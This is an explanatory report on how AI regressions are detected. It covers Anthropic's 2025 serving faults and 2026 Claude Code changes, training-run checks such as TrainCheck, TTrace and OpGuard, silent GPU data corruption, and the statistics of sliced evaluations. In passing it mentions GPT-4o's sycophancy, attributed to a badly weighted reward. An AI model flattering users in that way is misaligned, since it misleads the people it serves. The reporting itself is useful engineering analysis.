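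Suppose the model gives a closing bracket a 95% probability. If the software drops the bracket, it has to choose from the tokens that make up the other 5%, and the code comes out wrong even though the model predicted the bracket correctly. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

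### Harm per request and harm per user

The routing was "sticky": once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. This affects how to read the figure of 0.8%. Imagine 1,000 users who send 100 requests each, of which 0.8%, or 800 requests, go to the wrong server. Who receives them depends on what the software routes as a unit:

| Unit of routing | Users affected (expected) | Misrouted requests per affected user |
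|---|---|---|
| Single request | 552 | 1.4 |
| Conversation of 20 requests | 39 | 20 |
| All of a user's requests | 8 | 100 |

A chart of misrouted requests would show 0.8% in all three rows. Stickiness reduces the number of people affected, but each of them has a much worse experience because they get repeated poor answers in the same piece of work.

Anthropic also reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. (Claude Code is its coding agent, a program in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands.) This share can be much higher than 0.8% because heavy users send many messages. Even without stickiness, someone who sends 45 requests at an error rate of 0.8% has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted.

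The 30% figure measures how widely the error spread, and a user with one misrouted request counts the same as a user with many. To see how concentrated the errors were, an operator would also need to know, for example, how many users had more than half of their requests misrouted. Anthropic said that some users were affected more severely, but gave no such number.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

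The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and did not affect customers who used the models through Anthropic's API. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models were not the cause.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added notices and made the effort selector easier to use, but most users kept the default. On 7 April it restored the higher setting and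 called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

This was barely a silent regression. Anthropic had seen a loss in the tests and accepted it, but misjudged how much users would mind.

The caching bug was an error in a change that Anthropic shipped to Claude Code on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for an edit are available on later turns. It also keeps the history in a cache, a temporary store that makes long histories cheaper to resend. After an hour of inactivity, the history is no longer in the cache, and reprocessing it is slow and expensive. To reduce that work, the change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session.

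Instead, the software cleared earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose each turn produces one block of reasoning, and the software keeps one block when the user returns. Ten turns later the history should hold 11 blocks, but with the bug it would hold only the latest. Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

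On 16 April, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. With it, Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt, the instructions that Claude receives before the user's request. The instruction was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

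Anthropic did not say how many tasks that evaluation contained, or how many of the other evaluations showed no drop. If 3% was the worst of many results, it may overstate the loss, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The company also said that the line lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes. OpenAI suspected a similar combined effect from the changes in its GPT-4o update.

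InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after their removal was announced. The user wrote a workaround that improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the workaround targeted five problems at once.

### From onset to fix

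| Fault | Onset | First reports | Diagnosis | Fix | Days to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025, worse from 29 August | Early August, with a spike on 29 August | By 4 September | 4 September; on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September | 30 |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | Late August | By 28 August for Opus 4.1 | 28 August for Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 3 |
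| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Not needed, since the change was deliberate | 7 April | 34 |
| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | Took over a week | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 |

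The dates of the first reports are the least certain, because users complained about Claude in general and nobody could match each complaint to a fault. Anthropic says the reports began in early August 2025, while The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) dates most of them from late August onward.

Anthropic notices failures much faster when they produce errors. *Elevated errors across many models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a fault on 16 June 2026 made about 10% of requests to Sonnet and Opus models return errors. The fault began at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic had announced an investigation by 17:29. The routing error had affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but those requests still got answers.

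### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic's usual checks before a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a canary release. After the 2025 faults, it said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a rough example, if misrouted requests lost 20 points of accuracy, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall average by 0.16 points, well within the noise of a 5,000-question test. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test questions passed through the same router as users' requests. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests it had not been doing so.

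Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude may notice the error message and repair the code, so a test that scores only the finished program records a success. Claude is less likely to recover when a user's whole conversation goes to the wrong server, and an evaluation made of short, separate tasks would underestimate that harm.

Overlapping faults made diagnosis harder still. Engineers often test a suspected cause by undoing a change and checking whether the problem stops. When three faults are active, undoing the change behind one of them leaves many users still complaining, so engineers may wrongly rule out a change that was partly to blame. In late August 2025, Sonnet 4 had the routing error, the output corruption and possibly the compiler fault. Symptoms differed by platform, and some users saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on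 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which had looked routine.

Anthropic fixed the faults piecemeal. In a notice quoted by Willison (2025), it said that a faulty rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until the early morning of 28 August. The dates match those of the output corruption, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 9 September that it had resolved two bugs. Three days later it found that one of them, apparently the compiler fault, was also affecting Opus 3.

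The 2026 changes also reached different users on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's own use of the product was falsely reassuring, partly because many staff worked with builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An internal experiment at Anthropic made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had already missed the bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which is unlikely to happen in a quick test.

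Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the ones that would have helped them reproduce a bug. Relaxing those limits would make faults easier to find but would reduce users' privacy.

People outside Anthropic had more freedom to study their own records. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found, although its post-mortem does not confirm every claim in the audit.

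### The promised changes, and whether they worked

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, continuous quality tests on production systems, and tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

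The Claude Code faults came six months later. A user called data-ottawa asked on the forum Hacker News why the production evaluations had not caught the prompt change or the caching bug. The evaluations probably missed them because the 2025 plan was aimed at the servers. A test that sends questions to the API does not load Claude Code's system prompt or leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers were unaffected. The earlier measures may have helped with this, but the company did not say how it confirmed it.

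The 2026 promises cover more of the surrounding software. Under them, more staff will use the exact public build, and every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, including tests of what individual lines do. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a trial period and a gradual rollout. These measures address the length limit quite directly. They would help less with bugs like the caching bug unless the tests include long, interrupted sessions.

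Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer, and tested it on the code changes that had introduced the caching bug. When given the other repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, in code the engineers already knew was faulty, and the result does not show how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

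Anthropic now relies more on such reviews. By October 2026 Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's code, and nobody on the team had a complete mental picture of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One code change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. There is little public evidence on whether the 2026 measures have prevented further regressions. A lack of new post-mortems would not show that they had, because a company can only write one about a fault it has found.

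## Can checks inside a training run catch a fault before the loss curve shows it?

Checks inside a training run can often catch a fault before the loss curve shows it if the fault makes the program compute something other than what its engineers specified, as happened with BLOOM's mismatched copies. These checks examine individual numbers that a training step produces, either by testing rules that should hold in any correct run or by comparing the numbers with a second computation that should give the same results.

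### Why the loss and the gradient norm dilute local errors

The training loss is an average over all the tokens in a batch. Suppose a batch holds four million tokens and a fault raises the loss by 1 on forty of them. The average rises by 0.00001, far less than it normally varies from one batch to the next.

The gradient norm has a similar weakness. If a group of weights contributes a share $q$ of the squared norm, and a fault multiplies that group's gradient by $m$, the norm grows by a factor of

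$$\sqrt{1+q\,(m^2-1)}.$$

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a fault in *Plumbline*, which presents Amazon's system for checking training software. When they split the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, one small group of weights received eight times its correct gradient because the software summed that gradient across the GPUs twice. If those weights normally contributed 0.01% of the squared norm of the whole model's gradient, the error raised the norm by only 0.3%.

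Large errors can also go unnoticed if nobody knows what the loss should be. In another of Amazon's tests, the software loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its tests for stable training.

Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Tests of whole runs were the first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed. These tests were lenient because they did not check the value of the loss. A stricter test would have caught the swapped matrices.

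Checking each GPU's numbers before the software averages them improves monitoring and adds little overhead. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes measuring how much the loss, gradient norm and gradient direction differ between GPUs. Some variation is normal because each GPU trains on different data, so these measures can suggest a fault but can't prove one.

### TrainCheck: rules inferred from runs that work

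Before building TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent training errors, mostly from GitHub issue reports. Users' own code and the training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical routines and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. They picked well-documented errors that someone had already diagnosed, so the percentages are weak evidence about errors that nobody noticed.

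Testing a model before training would miss most such errors. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for such tests, examined 18 errors released by the TrainCheck team and classified 15 of them as errors the tool cannot detect. Those 15 arose in places such as the training loop, data loading or communication between GPUs, so a check has to run inside the real job to catch them.

TrainCheck infers training invariants from runs that people believe to be correct, such as official tutorials, because training software changes so often that a handwritten list would soon be out of date. It adds logging code that records which functions the program calls, how the model and optimizer change, and the context, such as the step number and the GPU. For each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix), it saves a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Hashes are enough to tell whether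 two tensors are equal, and saving every tensor in full would be far too slow.

It then fills in five templates with items from the log. One template is for two values that stay equal, and another is for an event that always happens during a second event. A third is for functions that the program calls in a fixed order, and a rule of this kind catches the common beginner's mistake of not clearing the old gradients before computing new ones. The other two constrain the arguments and outputs of functions.

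Most of these candidate rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck has to work out. Take the rule that BLOOM's software broke. The table shows a simplified log in which the template "two values stay equal" is tried on three pairs of weights:

| Pair of weights | Stay equal? | Split across GPUs? | On different GPUs? | In GPU memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A LayerNorm weight and its copy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
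| Two pieces of one large matrix | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two different LayerNorm weights | No | No | No | Yes |

TrainCheck starts with all the conditions that the equal pair meets: the weights are unsplit, on different GPUs, and in GPU memory. It checks that no unequal pair meets all three, then drops any condition that every unequal pair also meets, which here is "in GPU memory". The remaining rule is that unsplit weights must match across the GPUs of a tensor-parallel group. The full rule must also compare the same layer at the same step. If no set of conditions separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, TrainCheck discards the candidate.

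This search for conditions matters because the most useful rules may rarely hold in the raw log. Here, 38 pairs of weights differed for every pair that matched, so a method that kept only the rules that usually hold would have discarded this one.

Jiang and colleagues inferred the rule from a two-GPU run of an official example that used a different optimizer. They then applied it to their reproduction of the BLOOM fault. Clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one value would have been enough to trigger the alarm. Only the LayerNorm weights broke the rule, which pointed engineers to the way the optimizer handled those weights.

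The team reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a bug that ended training too early, because each step was correct and the tool does not track simple counters. It also missed a bug that corrupted the saved copy of a model without affecting training.

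TrainCheck helped researchers find six previously unknown bugs when they investigated unresolved complaints from users. Developers have since fixed three. In one of the six, the user had created the optimizer before other software replaced the model's parameters. The optimizer kept updating the old parameters, so the model learned nothing.

The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when they inferred the rules from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. Even so, someone has to read the reports. In the case of the misplaced optimizer, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. Many of the 48 were for not calling a function that the program's type of model doesn't use. This case was a hard test because the rules came from one example of a very different model.

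Six example programs can yield about 3,000 rules, of which the team kept the 100 it considered most important. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although training very small models took up to 1.6 times as long.

The share of errors TrainCheck catches depends on the example programs that supply its rules. With rules from two earlier runs of the same program under other settings, it caught on average 91% of the errors it was able to detect. With rules from five randomly chosen tutorials, it caught 76%. Only one of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used a "mixture of experts", where each token passes through only some parts of the model, so random tutorials seldom produced the rule needed to catch a bug in that feature. An example that itself contains a fault could also cause TrainCheck to classify the fault as normal.

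### TTrace: comparison within a tolerance

Many calculations have no simple rule to check, but a second program may exist that should produce the same numbers. Rounding makes the two programs' results hard to compare. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs that split a calculation add numbers in a different order from a single GPU, so two correct programs will usually disagree slightly.

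Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, address this problem. (Their lead author is not the Jiang who led the work on TrainCheck.) TTrace runs one training step of a program that uses many GPUs, and the same step of a trusted version on one GPU, with identical starting weights and data. It reassembles the tensors that the GPUs had divided among them, and computes the relative difference between each tensor $B$ and its counterpart $A$ in the trusted version:

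$$\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}.$$

To estimate the effect of rounding alone, TTrace runs the trusted version a second time with random changes to the input, each about the size of one rounding error. The differences between these two runs show how rounding errors grow from layer to layer. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected error in the forward calculation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. TTrace uses the measured differences to set a tolerance for each tensor, and if the program being tested differs from the trusted version by far more than that, it reports a bug. It can then find where the error began by giving each module the same inputs in both programs, so that an error in one module doesn't spread to the next.

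TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and its companion library. It found one of the bugs in 54 seconds, whereas the loss curves of the faulty and correct programs took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to drift 3% apart.

The drawback is that a real error can be smaller than the tolerance. Amazon's Plumbline also uses a tolerance for some of its checks, set at four times the measured noise. In correct runs the difference reached 3.44 times the noise, which leaves little room to lower the threshold. The smallest difference among steps with known defects that failed the check was 4.35 times the noise. We can't tell from that figure how many defects fell below four times the noise and passed.

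### OpGuard: comparison bit by bit

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, remove the tolerance and require two runs to match in every bit. They call this bitwise alignment. If $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are matching points in the two runs, and $T_1(b_k)$ and $T_2(b_k)$ are the tensors at point $k$, OpGuard reports

$$k^*=\min\{k: T_1(b_k)\neq T_2(b_k)\}.$$

All the matched tensors before $k^*$ are identical, so engineers can start their search there.

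A short trial run identifies operations that both programs must perform, such as a layer normalization, even if they schedule the work differently. During the main run, OpGuard reduces each tensor entering or leaving an operation to a 32-bit fingerprint. It cuts the tensor into 32-bit words and combines them with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of the words have a 1 in that position. Changing any single bit therefore changes the fingerprint, and a random corruption leaves it unchanged only about once in four billion times. Swapping two rows of a tensor always leaves it unchanged, as do two identical corruptions that cancel out. After the run, OpGuard pairs the fingerprints by operation, tensor size and GPU, skips those without a partner, and looks for the first mismatch.

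Exact comparison works only if engineers control harmless sources of variation. They fix the random seeds, the data order, the choice of library routines and the order in which GPUs add their results. They deliberately don't fix the timing of custom code, because correct code should give the same answer whatever the timing. Any difference that remains is therefore evidence of a bug.

The main case comes from ByteDance, which was training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, the gradient norm triggered an alert. Experts spent five days repeating runs, changing settings and swapping pieces of code without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. It occurred in the code that computed gradients for the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every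 token, and it occasionally corrupted a few rows. The bug had been in the machine learning library PyTorch for seven years.

The faulty run's losses matched those of a correct run exactly through step 3,080. The fault occurred in the second half of that step, when the program computes gradients, and the corrupted table first affected the loss at step 3,081. The difference was 0.00001 on a loss of about 4.5, or roughly two parts in a million. Between ordinary runs, anyone would dismiss such a gap as rounding. It was informative here only because the runs had matched exactly until then, and it still didn't show which operation had failed. An early version of OpGuard located the first use of the corrupted table, one operation after the fault, and a short test confirmed the source. Engineers estimated the time with OpGuard at 15 minutes.

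ByteDance has used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and Zhou and colleagues report that it led engineers to the faulty operation in all of them. For the 11 failures with reliable records, diagnosis took four hours to 14 days by hand and 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent inspecting the result, and apparently leave out the time needed to rerun the training. When a team first applies OpGuard to a new model, it usually has to dismiss two to ten harmless mismatches, such as unused padding. After that, OpGuard raised no false alarms in the 20 cases.

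These cases are strong evidence that OpGuard finds causes quickly, but weaker evidence that it catches faults nobody has noticed, because engineers used it after something had already looked wrong. Running it all the time would slow training, which takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in the usual debugging mode and nearly twice as long with full coverage. Some teams do use it preventively, by comparing runs before and after a change to the training software.

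Zhou and colleagues also tried TTrace on the 20 failures, and it flagged 11. It missed the smallest corruptions and some intermittent errors that depended on timing. The test was somewhat unfavourable to TTrace, because only four of the cases could run on a single GPU and the researchers had to supply a substitute reference for the rest. Still, the result shows that a check with a tolerance can miss small faults. The advantage of a tolerance is that engineers can compare two programs that add numbers in different orders, which exact comparison can't do without extra work to make the arithmetic identical.

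### Hardware that computes wrongly

Some of the faults in these cases were in the chips. Silent data corruption happens when hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of its effects on language model training to use real defective machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta for training runs on 16,000 GPUs, in which hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. About 1.4% of those failures, or roughly one every eight days, were silent corruption by a GPU.

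Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices, because a GPU may fail only on particular operations and input values. Memory error correction and temperature sensors showed nothing unusual. Testing chips only when they are new would not be enough either, since about 40% of the defects appeared around a year after installation.

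The loss is an unreliable signal here too. When the researchers changed a tenth of the tensor values by 1% or 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Closer inspection slows training. Checking hashes only when GPUs exchange data added 4.3% to the running time and could identify a faulty GPU, but not the faulty operation. Checking after every operation added 684%. Heavy monitoring can even hide the fault. On two of the GPUs, it changed the timing enough to make errors less frequent.

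ByteDance therefore searches in two stages. It first runs the same data through two groups of GPUs and compares hashes at a few points, which reduces speed by about 3%. Once it has found the group with the fault, it compares all the tensors there. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents this way. A light version of OpGuard, which runs continuously with about 1% overhead, has found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Both counts come from ByteDance, so some of these machines may also be included in the 40 incidents.

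Other systems check for corruption while training continues. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per two million, with monitoring that slowed training by 0.86%. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, performs every operation twice and compares the results, using idle GPU time to keep the overhead between 3% and 14%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest step after detecting a suspicious update effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

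Checks meant for hardware can also catch software bugs, since a hash mismatch looks the same whatever caused it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, reports that hash checks exposed race conditions, communication bugs and copies of the model that had diverged.

### Where the reference runs out

Comparing two runs cannot expose a fault they share. When Amazon tested the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the training software excluded the token that ends a reply from the loss, so the model was not being trained to stop. Two runs of that software would have matched perfectly. Wen and colleagues found the fault by comparing the training data with the format in the model's official release. They had no independent implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline reported no result for its layers.

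A smaller rerun may not reproduce the fault. ByteDance once could not reproduce a failure from a 1,024-machine run on 512 machines, because the faulty machine was not among them. Even correct runs can differ when their size changes. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, moving from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. However, controlling the sources of variation to make training repeatable changed the time per step at ByteDance by less than 0.01%.

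All these methods test whether the program carries out its instructions correctly. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude poor choices of training settings from TrainCheck's scope. A badly weighted reward, the apparent cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, would pass every check described here.

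## How should results be divided into slices, and what can slices miss?

Engineers have to score the model's answers to catch a regression like GPT-4o's. Scoring each slice separately keeps gains in some slices from hiding losses in others. But checking many slices produces many false alarms, and it still misses important slices that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing slices and setting tolerances

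Teams can choose some slices based on known risks. A hospital would score a diagnostic model separately for each age group, and the operator of a multilingual chatbot would do so for each language. Teams can choose other slices based on past incidents. After its caching bug, for example, Anthropic had good reason to keep a slice of coding sessions that sit idle for over an hour. It is also useful to divide results by chip type, cloud platform, request length or the personality a user has chosen, because a fault often affects only some of these groups. Software can record these properties automatically for every request.

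A release test should compare each slice with its own earlier score, because a slice can score low without having regressed. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual language models, groups languages by the resources available for them and reports the same stepwise differences in scores between groups in every model checkpoint, so an update did not cause those gaps.

For each slice, the team sets a tolerance, the largest fall it will accept. It might allow half a point on questions about drug doses and three points on film recommendations. With $A$ for the aggregate, $a_i$ for the accuracy on slice $i$, and $t$ and $t_i$ for the tolerances, the new version has to satisfy

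$$A'\ge A-t\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i'\ge a_i-t_i\ \text{ for every slice } i.$$

If a rule allows each release to score up to one point lower than the previous one, ten releases can lose ten points without breaking it. Also comparing each release with a frozen reference prevents this.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tested slices on an agent that repairs software. They ran it on 500 real issues before and after four changes, and counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all:

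| Change | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Regressed slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the average by more than five points but still made some slices worse. These counts are probably quite noisy, because each slice held only 5 to 19 issues. The method had also grouped the issues so that the old version solved nearly all or nearly none of those in a slice. A slice that the old version solved completely can't improve, only stay the same or get worse. If it holds six issues and the new version solves each with a probability of 90%, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.9^6$, or 47%.

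CASPER is mainly meant to save testing costs. Engineers run one to four issues from each slice on the new version, and CASPER uses the results and the agent's logs to rank the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. Muse and colleagues found that this ranking worked better than a random order.

### Small samples and many slices

The running example's 2% slice has 100 cases. If each version answers its own sample, the standard error of the fall from 90% to 80% is

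$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.05,$$

or 5 points, so the fall is two standard errors. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and analysts conventionally call a result significant if it is below 5%.

A team that had planned to check only this slice would have some reason to hold back the update. The same result is much weaker evidence if the team checks 200 slices. These can overlap, since one request may be both long and in Portuguese. If nothing had really changed, about ten of the 200 would still look significant, half of them for the worse. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which requires a difference of 3.66 standard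 errors, and the fall from 90% to 80% is much smaller than that.

More cases would help. The table shows roughly how many each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall:

| True fall in accuracy | If the team tests one slice | If it tests 200, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 510 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 1,800 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 9,900 |

Testing 200 slices therefore takes about two and a half times as many cases per slice. Few teams can collect that many for every slice, so they should collect extra cases for the slices where a loss would do the most harm. When they compute the average, they then have to weight each slice by its share of live traffic. Otherwise, expanding the 2% slice to 500 cases and leaving the rest alone would give that slice 9% of the weight.

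A less strict alternative to Bonferroni is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the first $k$ slices. With 200 slices and $\alpha=0.05$, ten slices with p-values of 0.002 would all pass, because the limit for the tenth is 0.0025. Bonferroni would flag none of them. But the procedure helps mainly when many slices have changed. The slice in the running example, with its p-value of 0.046, would pass only if at least 182 of the 200 slices had p-values that low.

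A correction also makes it easier to miss real losses. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore judges methods both by the share of their flags that are false and by the share of truly bad groups they miss. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), for example, compares two clinical models on 158 subgroups chosen in advance. For cardiac patients aged 80 or over, the estimated gap between the models was 0.307, above the priority threshold of 0.25. The group was too small for a reliable result, so the study classified no subgroup as high priority. This does not show that the two models work equally well for these patients.

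None of these corrections works if a team chooses which slices to test after looking at the results, because it has in effect tested every slice it looked at but corrects only for the few it picked. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for such analyses, describes choosing slices this way as a common malpractice.

### Checking suspicious slices again

The same trade-off applies to a release gate. Suppose a team divides the 5,000-case test into 50 slices of 100 and blocks any update that lowers a slice's score by five points or more. The gate would catch the fall from 90% to 80% about 86% of the time. But a slice with no real change in performance would still show a fall of at least five points 14% of the time, so a harmless update would fail on about seven slices and almost never pass.

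One solution is to retest suspicious slices on new cases. With 500 new cases per version and the same five-point limit, an unchanged slice fails only 0.5% of the time, while the damaged slice fails 99% of the time. Blocking an update only if the same slice fails both tests reduces the chance of blocking a harmless update from nearly 100% to about 3.5%. Retesting requires roughly 7,000 new labelled cases per release, and the gate still misses the damaged slice about 15% of the time, mostly because the first test is small.

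*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses a similar second check to find where a language model's errors concentrate. Its procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. On about half of the questions, it compares the error rates with and without each property. It also randomly shuffles the properties among the questions to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. A difference that stands out from those chance results must then reappear on the other half, in the same direction and be at least ten points.

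In one analysis of 115 questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of ten points or more on the first half. Only one of these differences stood out from the shuffled versions, and it shrank from 36 points on the first half to 5 on the second. As with the "secretary" figure earlier, picking the largest of many differences had probably exaggerated it.

JANUS also misses many real differences. In simulations of tests with 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the test, before JANUS confirmed it 80% of the time. The shuffling also had no clear advantage over standard methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a limit of 10%, selected the same properties on all three test sets and produced fewer false reports when no real pattern existed.

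### Pooling across related slices

Some slices will stay small whatever the team does. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 patients drawn from hospital records. The set had 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were 80 or older, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age group and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

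Pooling uses results from related slices to steady the estimate for a small one. In its simplest form, it pulls each result towards the average. If $d$ is the measured change on a slice, $\bar d$ the average change, $\sigma$ the standard error of $d$, and $\tau$ the typical spread of true changes between slices, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat d=\bar d+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(d-\bar d).$$

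Herlihy and colleagues propose a more flexible version. They fit a regression with a term for each attribute, such as being over 80, and one for each full combination. A penalty keeps each term near zero unless the data support it. The estimate for a small group can then draw on data from other groups of the same age or sex. These estimates were much more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without becoming overconfident. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly pools data across subdomains of the same domain.

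Pooling can hide a regression that affects only one slice. Suppose the average change is zero and true changes usually differ between slices by about 2 points. The 10-point fall, with its standard error of 5 points, then becomes a pooled estimate of only a 1.4-point fall. That is sensible if the measured fall was mostly noise. But when a bug damages one slice and spares its neighbours, the neighbours are a poor guide to that slice, so a team should look at the unpooled result too.

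### Searching for slices nobody has named

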